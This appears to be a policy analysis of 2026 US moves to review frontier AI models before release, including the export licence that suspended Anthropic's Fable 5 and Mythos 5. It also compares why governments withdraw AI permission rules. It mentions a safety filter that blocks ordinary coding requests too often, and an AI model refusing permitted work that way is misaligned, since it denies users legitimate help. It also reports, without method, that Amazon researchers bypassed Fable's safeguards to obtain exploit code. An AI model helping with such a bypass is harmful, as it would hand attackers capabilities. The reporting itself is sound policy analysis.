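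The 30-day period in the order ends when the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners. Many reports, including Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) and WIRED's coverage, instead describe it as the period before public release. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by the law firm Fenwick, describes the period correctly and notes that the delay before public release can therefore be longer than 30 days in practice.

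If Larkfield plans to give Heron to partners on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, the different versions produce these dates:

| Version | Earliest government access | Days before partners | Days before the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| May draft, up to 90 days before partners | 3 June | 90 | 120 |
| Signed order, up to 30 days before partners | 2 August | 30 | 60 |
| Common misreading, 30 days before the public | 1 September | 0 | 30 |

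Under the misreading, the government and the partners would receive Heron on the same day, so officials would have no early access to the model and no chance to warn Larkfield before others had it.

The period is also a maximum, so a developer that gave officials three days would still be within the terms of section 3. Early reports on the May draft mistook its maximum for a minimum. Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026) described access "at least 90 days" before public release, but the leaked text has "up to 90 days" before release to partners.

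Section 3 sets no length for the partner stage. If Larkfield's partners needed four months to repair their software, the public might get Heron five months after officials first saw it. The section also doesn't address a developer that releases straight to the public. The sensible reading is that the 30 days would then run to the public launch, which is the only case in which the common description is correct.

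### A framework that few people have seen

Officials had until 1 August to finish the framework. On 3 August a White House official told Axios that it had been "complete by the deadline" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and on 4 August the White House held a meeting to explain the final version to companies.

Attendees included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini found it unclear whether the text was final, despite the official's statement the day before.

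The order itself lists subjects that the framework should cover, including confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property. Beyond that, the public knows only what anonymous sources have told reporters:

- Officials told companies that they would not test open-weight models for now. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report in the Chinese business daily Yicai, attributes this to two people familiar with the meeting. If it is right, the framework leaves out the models that a developer cannot take back after release.
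- No single agency or official is in charge. The same report names Cairncross, Bessent and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as joint leaders.
- The framework will probably resemble the testing that was already happening, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Google, for example, announced on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.
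- It is unclear whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner. When Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) asked, the European Union declined to comment and the United Kingdom did not respond.

The White House has given very little justification for withholding the text. The order makes the benchmark secret, but not the framework. The official who spoke to Axios acknowledged this, but said it "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The order also does not require publication, but neither point explains what harm publication would do.

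Because of the secrecy, companies that the White House did not invite have to decide whether to join a voluntary scheme without knowing its terms, including how the government would protect their models from theft. A start-up with no objection to testing might reasonably stay out for that reason alone.

### Requests for publication

Five Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026), led by Kirsten Gillibrand, wrote to six senior officials on 3 August, the day the White House announced that the framework was complete. They asked nine questions and requested an unclassified answer within 30 days. They wanted to know the standards for restricting a model, the legal authority for doing so, who makes the decision and how a company can challenge it. They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated "jailbreak", a trick that gets past a model's safeguards, from a capability too dangerous to release.

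Trump thought in May that a review procedure might make America lose its lead over China. The senators share his concern about China, but see it as a reason for Congress to write a public framework into law. They argue that customers who can't predict when Washington will restrict an American model may turn to Chinese ones. The framework they want would be flexible enough for the government to act quickly on real dangers.

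In September more than two dozen organisations asked the White House to publish the text of its AI framework. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) lists among them the conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity and R Street Institute, and the consumer group Public Citizen. The organisations argue that secrecy could entrench the largest laboratories because open-source developers don't know the rules. Earlier that month, the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued the administration to enforce a freedom of information request for the framework and the legal authority behind it.

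The White House instead added another voluntary arrangement. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls, and takes it as a sign that the United States will stay with self-regulation. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, however, argues that review is already "voluntary" in name only, largely because of the export licence episode.

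The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents American developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. The answer matters to countries such as the United Kingdom, whose AI Security Institute runs its own tests on frontier models.

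## The 18-day export licence on two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. While the requirement was in force, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back its new model, GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. Commerce lifted the requirement on 30 June.

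| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public release | Release to selected partners | Officials have a preview |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone | No change |
| 26 June | Still off | Allowed for listed organisations | Preview for about 20 companies |
| 30 June | Licence requirement lifted, back the next day | Licence requirement lifted | Preview continues |
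| 9 July | Available | Selected partners | Public release |

### Three days in public use

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public and had filters to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic had shared the earlier Mythos Preview.

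A source close to Anthropic said the company had notified the government several times before launching Fable and the government had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). But *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before the launch. The administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic had then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to the company said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

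Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials, according to Axios.

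Accounts of the next day differ. One official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. Either way, Anthropic left Fable running. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

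Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that developers' automated work stopped partway through and that companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Some of the government's own analysts also lost access, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

### How a rule about foreigners stopped the release

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover "technology" as well as physical goods. Under their "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States legally counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that, for individuals, "foreign" means anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

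If a German engineer working in Chicago on a temporary visa sends Fable a question, then on Commerce's reading Anthropic has exported the model to Germany. Her German colleague who has a green card can use it freely. Both are in Chicago, so Anthropic could not tell them apart by location. It would have needed reliable proof of immigration status from every user, and it had none. The order took effect at once, and Lutnick's letter warned of criminal and civil penalties, so the safe course was to shut the models down. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that barring them could shut out researchers needed to fix the problem.

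Commerce could move this fast because it used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. BIS can send one without first publishing a proposal or inviting comments. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that these letters don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global (2026)). The 12 June letter was in effect a recall of two models already in use, and from then on a permission requirement for them.

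It is doubtful that using a model remotely counts as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website. Fable's users receive only its answers, not its weights or code. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

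Commerce's best reply is the risk of distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. But the deemed export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled person can, with much effort, work back from it to the original. Harvard Law Review reasonably asks why the possibility of distillation should be treated more strictly than the possibility of reverse engineering.

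The order was also far broader than its stated basis. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited deals with diversion to military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, yet the order also covered Canadians and Britons. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the case for a sweeping order, in which the government stops the export first and settles the technical merits later. This argument supports the order's speed better than its legal basis, because it assumes there was an export to stop. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order.

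### The dispute over Amazon's finding

Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The two sides disagree about how dangerous this was.

David Sacks gave the administration's version on X the next day. He said a trusted partner had shown a way through the barrier between the consumer product and Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. According to Sacks, officials asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the order when Amodei refused (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). The same article cites Semafor's report that officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about Fable. Kessler told Congress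 that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

Anthropic, a party to the dispute that was preparing to sell shares to the public, reports giving the same tasks to less capable models. It said Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, had described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known.

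Many outside security experts agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led an open letter that gained more than 40 signatures within days. He explained in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that Fable could produce a "proof of concept" for a flaw, but only the Mythos models could turn one into a fully automated attack. Some signatories work at companies that depend on such tools for defence, which gives them relevant expertise but also meant they could lose from the order.

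Others thought Anthropic had brought the trouble on itself. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, said the company had marketed its product as a munition until a government believed it (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

Anthropic seems to be right on the narrow question. If models already on the market could do everything in Amazon's report, withdrawing Fable didn't keep any of it from attackers. In the statements above, officials don't identify anything in the report that those models couldn't do.

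But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable, and a more persistent attacker might get more. Only safeguards kept Fable's users from using the abilities of Mythos, and Amazon had found a gap in them within two days of the launch. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. An official who took this risk seriously had a reason for caution that tests of weaker models can't remove. The same reason applies to every very capable model today, because all of them have imperfect safeguards. Anthropic complained that this standard would halt all new releases by frontier developers.

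Amazon's finding also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get past and was available only to selected partners. The dispute over Anthropic's growing list of partners explains this better, and it fits the legal ground Lutnick chose, the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

Some observers suspected revenge, because the Pentagon was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied any connection. The request to OpenAI two weeks later counts against revenge as the whole explanation, because Sam Altman had sat beside Trump at the G7 summit the week before. Still, the Pentagon dispute may have made officials less patient with Anthropic.

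### What changed before the licence requirement ended

Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington by 14 June, but the talks ended two days later without agreement. According to press accounts, officials demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass. Herrera and Nolan note that many security experts think no developer can currently build such safeguards. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to lift the requirement and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

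The government first eased the restrictions on 26 June, for users it had chosen. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the list had over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time", according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026). Fable, which had more safeguards than Mythos 5, remained unavailable, and the Pentagon and the NSA still had to agree to its return.

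Meanwhile Anthropic trained a stricter filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The new filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and Fable's filters were already overcautious by design. The gain in security may be small, because Anthropic passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that it says could find the same vulnerabilities.

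CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the old safeguards, which other officials had considered too weak for Fable to stay online.

Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

1. **Early access.** Officials will receive models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, in time to test both before broad release. Anthropic staff will work alongside them.
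2. **Information.** Anthropic will quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the new safeguards it builds in response, and send them its threat reports before publication.
3. **Research.** It will set up teams for joint work on AI security and provide computing power for government testing.
4. **Standards.** It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

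These commitments do not specify a number of days for testing or give officials the right to refuse a release. Anthropic describes them as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so it is hard to tell how much the order added.

Separately, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would measure how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison is correct. An agreed scale might have shortened the argument in June, though officials would have less reason to trust a score if the developer assigned it.

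### Withdrawal or settlement

On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, in a letter quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026). Legally this was a withdrawal, but it came with conditions, which Reuters saw and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could bring the requirement back if Anthropic failed to do these things or if circumstances changed.

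The end of the controls is therefore better described as a settlement. On 12 June officials had asked Anthropic to fix or remove a product, and by 30 June they had its promise to cooperate on models it had not yet released. Even in the post announcing that the controls were gone, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on access to Mythos 5 for its other domestic and foreign partners.

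The threat of restrictions remained after the licence requirement ended. In July Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the path in the June executive order.

### GPT-5.6: a request in place of an order

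OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when two White House offices asked it to limit the release to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 companies, and Axios reported that the government had approved each one. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had "shared" their participation with the government, which sounds more like notification than a request for approval.

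The same post argues that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. OpenAI had accepted the process as a short-term step towards a broad release. It judged Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at carrying out complete attacks. But on one test of exploiting software flaws, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. An administration official had told Axios in June that any model at Mythos's level would need to go through the administration.

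CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official objected to the phrase in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days later than planned. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talking to the administration, and praised the government's technical abilities (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)).

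The White House official was right about the law, since OpenAI could have declined the request. But two weeks earlier, Commerce had taken a competitor's models off the market within hours of a refusal. OpenAI also had no published standard to meet and no end date for the tests. Both companies asked the administration to replace these case-by-case negotiations with a fixed process.

When the Center for American Progress called in August for congressional hearings on restricted models, it named only Anthropic's models and GPT-5.6. Outsiders could easily miss a later case, because "is informed" letters are confidential and officials can ask a company to delay a launch without putting anything in writing. The public learned about the June restrictions from the two companies and from leaks.

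## Why permission rules are withdrawn

The Commerce Department lifted its export licence requirement for Anthropic's models as part of a deal, while India replaced its permission rule with a milder advisory. Governments have also dropped AI rules before signing them, postponed them, or revoked those of a previous government.

| Kind of withdrawal | Cases |
|---|---|
| Dropped or weakened before signing | Release bans in California (2024) and New York (2025); the May 2026 draft of the American review order |
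| Replaced after issue | India's permission rule (March 2024) |
| Revoked by a new government | President Biden's reporting duty (January 2025); the export licence for model weights (May 2025) |
| Postponed | The EU's checks on high-risk systems (July 2026) |
| Exchanged for commitments | The export licence on two Anthropic models (June 2026) |

Some of these were not strictly permission rules. Biden's rule only required companies to notify the government, the May 2026 draft was voluntary, and most companies subject to the EU's checks would carry them out themselves. These measures still belong in the comparison because they should have survived intact if governments withdrew only the strictest rules.

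### Biden's duty to report large training runs

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 (text on govinfo) required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly useful models that perform very well at tasks posing a serious security risk, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

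A developer had to report its current and planned training, who held the model's weights, and how it protected both from theft. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities. These included tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, or copy itself. China's filing system does not test for any of these abilities.

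The US Commerce Department sent companies a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024. Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). But companies did not yet have a common standard for safety tests, and the duty to report them gave officials no power to refuse a release.

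A draft rule that Commerce proposed in September 2024 would have made the reports quarterly (Federal Register, 2024). Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer of Heron, had planned a September training run above the threshold. Under the draft rule, it would have had to notify Commerce by 15 April. If Commerce had sent questions on 1 May, Larkfield would have had until 31 May to answer them, then 14 days to supply any missing answers and seven days to clarify any unclear ones. It could have launched Heron regardless of its answers.

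The reporting burden was small. Commerce estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports, or about 330 hours each if there were 15.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists it as the 59th of 78 items and gives no reason specific to AI. Three days later, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) objected to "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI". That phrase is a strange description of a reporting duty for at most 15 companies, though Biden's order also contained many other instructions.

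At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, Trump promised to cancel the order, according to The Washington Times (2024). Commerce didn't send its first survey until more than a month later, so experience of the duty can't have prompted the promise. Just over sixteen months after the revocation, Trump signed a new order inviting developers to give officials early access to their models, so his administration came to want much the same kind of information.

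### The export licence for model weights

Five days before Biden left office, the Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule. It created a worldwide licence requirement for exporting advanced AI chips and a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025).

Larkfield would have needed a licence or an exception to copy Heron's weights to a data centre abroad, but it could have published them for anyone to download without either. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains that the rule did not control open weights. The licence requirement therefore guarded against theft or careless transfer of a closed model, but not against deliberate publication.

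Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced that the department would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The department said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and offended dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". The press release does not mention model weights, and the department may have dropped the licence requirement for them mainly because it was in the same rule as the much more contentious controls on chips.

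Repealing a regulation requires more than a press release, and the remaining steps were slow. Commerce sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May, GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. It also found that Commerce's blanket refusal to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that the government has five years to bring a case over a violation. So when Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic on 12 June 2026, it already had a licence requirement for the weights of advanced closed models but had told its officials not to enforce it.

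The formal repeal seems to have come in November 2026, 18 months after the press release. The investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) reports the repeal and an exemption for American firms in five countries. This matches a 19 November rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That rule restored earlier chip licences and added new ones for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

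### The EU's checks on high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements that some AI systems must meet before they go on the market, depending on their use. A company selling software that ranks job applicants, for example, has to manage the software's risks, document how it works and show that it meets the requirements. For most stand-alone systems, the company assesses this itself, so it doesn't need anyone's approval.

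These duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and biometrics. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was signed on 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties were to start, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws regulate, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

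The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) describes the aims as simplification, a lighter burden and a response to "acknowledged implementation challenges". AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, points out that legislators also added a restriction, a ban from 2 December 2026 on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent.

### Unclear triggers, doubtful powers and missing procedures

The trigger in India's rule was too vague for anyone to apply. MeitY kept almost the same wording in the replacement advisory, which has not been withdrawn, so vagueness alone does not explain why MeitY withdrew the original rule. The vagueness did serious harm only while it could keep a product off the market.

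No other case fits this explanation well. Biden's duty and California's vetoed bill used the same numerical threshold, and Commerce's letter to Anthropic named the two models. The EU's high-risk categories fit partly, because Cooley, another law firm, lists "scope clarifications" among the changes that came with the delay. That shows there was some uncertainty about who was covered, but not that the uncertainty caused the postponement.

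India's rule also had no legal basis. Nachiappan says one of its central defects was that it cited no existing law that determined the consequences for companies that ignored it. But MeitY never gave this as its reason for retreating, and no court ruled on the question. The legal basis for the licence on Anthropic's models was also doubtful, and a customer sued a week before Commerce lifted the licence. But Lutnick kept the right to bring it back, so he probably did not accept that he lacked the power to impose it.

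Biden's critics also objected to the legal basis of his order. Adam Thierer, quoted in R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, said the White House "should not have tried to make AI laws by executive decree". Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center calls a "Cold War–era law". The Act lets the President demand information for studies of the industries that support national defence. Commerce argued that arms makers would build these models into their products, so the government had to know whether the models were reliable. This is an indirect justification for collecting safety tests, but it rests on a statute, and collecting information is a much smaller power than licensing.

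The Diffusion Rule and the EU's checks had the strongest legal basis. Congress has authorised Commerce to require export licences, and the European Parliament and the member states wrote the AI Act themselves. Neither rule stayed on schedule, but the stronger legal basis made withdrawal slower. Trump revoked Biden's order with one line in a list, and MeitY replaced its advisory in two weeks. Commerce could stop enforcing the Diffusion Rule at once but apparently needed another 18 months to repeal it. The EU took about eight months to change its law, and the change only delayed the checks.

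The best explanation for the EU's postponement is that the procedure for the checks wasn't in place. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and some countries had not set up the authorities to supervise those companies. Legislators delayed the checks instead of repealing them, which suggests the main problem was that companies and officials weren't ready, not that legislators opposed the checks themselves. A second postponement in 2027 would make this explanation less convincing.

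India also lacked a procedure, because it had named no office to receive applications. In June 2026 Commerce had officials who handle export licences, but no standard for deciding when a frontier model was safe enough. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described departing technical advisers and a worsening clash between Bessent and Cairncross, two of the officials handling the dispute. These problems may explain why the talks were so improvised, but not why the licence ended, because officials still had no published standard on 30 June.

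Biden's reporting duty is the clearest counterexample. Commerce had set quarterly dates, deadlines for each answer and even an email address for the notifications, but the duty still ended.

### Lobbying

The costs of a permission rule fall on a few companies, which know what a delay would cost them and have the money to contest the rule. The benefits are spread over millions of people, who may never learn that a review prevented some harm. Political scientists would therefore expect the companies to oppose the rule harder than the public defends it.

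American state laws fit this pattern. CSIS reports that an audit requirement in New York's RAISE Act met "fierce opposition" and was not in the signed version. California's legislators added a similar requirement to S.B. 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. These removals are better evidence than timing alone, because legislators cut the clauses that companies disliked and passed the rest. Illinois is an exception, since it approved S.B. 315 with mandatory outside audits.

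The cancelled signing in May 2026 also fits this explanation well. David Sacks reportedly called Trump to object, and the access period that companies had complained about then fell from 90 days to 30.

In India, start-ups complained loudly, and within three days ministers had announced that start-ups were exempt. The exemption matched the complaint so closely that the complaint very likely led to it. But 11 days later MeitY dropped the permission requirement for large platforms too, which start-ups had much less reason to demand. Nachiappan writes that foreign technology firms also objected strongly. They may have pressed the ministry in private, though there is no public record of what they asked for.

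The timing weakens the case that lobbying ended Biden's reporting duty. Trump promised in Iowa in December 2023 to repeal the order, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz didn't endorse him until July 2024. Andreessen, who sits on Meta's board, had criticised the compute threshold. The two men discussed the Republican proposals with Trump at a dinner, and Horowitz said the plan to repeal the order "sounds like a good plan to me", according to Fortune (2024). Their support may have strengthened Trump's promise, but their endorsement came too late to have caused it.

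Nvidia and other companies opposed the Diffusion Rule, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). But Commerce required licences for chip exports to five more countries in November 2026, so chip companies may not have got everything they wanted.

Lobbying is also a poor predictor of which rules a government will withdraw, because companies lobby over almost every rule, including those that survive. Companies were on both sides in June 2026, when Amazon's chief executive warned about Anthropic's model and Anthropic's customers demanded it back.

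### Fear of losing to a rival country

American officials have repeatedly given this reason. Trump cited China when he cancelled the May signing, Andreessen feared that the United States would "hamstring" itself while China did not, and BIS justified ending the Diffusion Rule as a way to protect America's "global AI dominance".

But the same fear also leads officials to impose restrictions, so it can't explain by itself why they lift them. The Biden administration adopted the Diffusion Rule for national security reasons, and worries about Chinese access contributed to the licence on Anthropic's models. Trump also signed the review order only 12 days after cancelling it, and in that time the access period had changed but competition with China had not.

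The fear probably does affect which harms officials notice. It makes a delay to an American launch seem helpful to China, and a dangerous release seem like a smaller or more distant problem. In India, by contrast, the founders who objected worried mostly about larger companies at home and abroad. The EU's wish to lighten burdens may reflect concern about competition from America and China, but the EU already had that concern when it passed the Act in 2024.

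### Rules that had served as leverage

A government may also lift a rule because it has got what it wanted. The licence on Anthropic's models fits this explanation best. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick listed what Anthropic had agreed to do and reserved the right to restore the licence if it failed, so timing is not the only evidence that these commitments led the government to lift the licence. Officials may not have planned this exchange from the start. They had first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable, and may have settled for cooperation on future models.

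Government pressure on developers also continued after the licence was withdrawn. Reddy argues in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the voluntary review was never likely to stay voluntary, because the secret benchmark and the joint choice of partners give developers strong reasons to take part. A government with this much influence can do without a formal licence.

India's ministry does not seem to have used its permission requirement to extract concessions. It kept the labels after dropping the requirement, but it also dropped its demand for compliance reports the day before they were due. A ministry seeking concessions would surely have waited for the reports.

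### The cases compared

In the table, "likely" means there is evidence beyond timing, such as a change that matched a specific demand. "Possible" means the condition was present but no firm evidence connects it to the decision. The last column adds a cause that is not among the six explanations above, because those six explain two of the withdrawals poorly.

| Case | Unusable trigger | No legal basis | No procedure | Lobbying | Rival country | Leverage | New government |
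|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State release bans, 2024–2025 | No | No | No | Likely | Possible | No | No |
| India's permission rule, 2024 | Possible | Possible | Possible | Likely | No | No | No |
| US reporting duty, 2025 | No | Possible | No | Possible | Possible | No | Likely |
| US licence for weights, 2025 | No | No | No | Possible | Possible | No | Likely |
| US draft review order, May 2026 | No | No | No | Likely | Possible | No | No |
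| US licence on Anthropic's models, June 2026 | No | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Likely | No |
| EU high-risk checks, 2026 | Possible | No | Likely | Possible | Possible | No | No |

Seven cases are very few for comparing seven explanations, and they are not independent. The Trump administration made four of the seven decisions, so the table partly reflects the habits of one government. India's rule lacked a usable trigger, a legal basis and a procedure, so it is impossible to tell from that case which defect mattered most. The sample is also biased towards cases that reached the press, since it would miss any in which officials privately asked a company to delay a model and then changed their minds.

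The official reasons are not much help either. MeitY gave no detailed explanation for its reversal, and the White House never published its reasons for dropping compulsory testing from the review order. When governments do give reasons, they choose ones that make them look good, such as listening to industry or protecting innovation, over less flattering ones such as a lack of staff.

Biden's reporting duty had a clear threshold, a procedure and at least an arguable legal basis, and it covered very few companies. Trump revoked it anyway, so it is fairly safe to conclude that good drafting is not enough to protect a rule from a new government that has promised to repeal it. Judging by China's filing system, bad drafting may not be enough to end a rule either, but that is less certain.

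### Why China's filing system has lasted

The legal text behind China's filing system does not make clear which services it covers or whether they must file before launch, but in practice an unsure company can telephone its local cyberspace office and ask. Developers in India faced an equally vague phrase and had no office to ask. An office that answers questions may therefore matter more than a perfect definition, and any government willing to pay for the staff could set one up.

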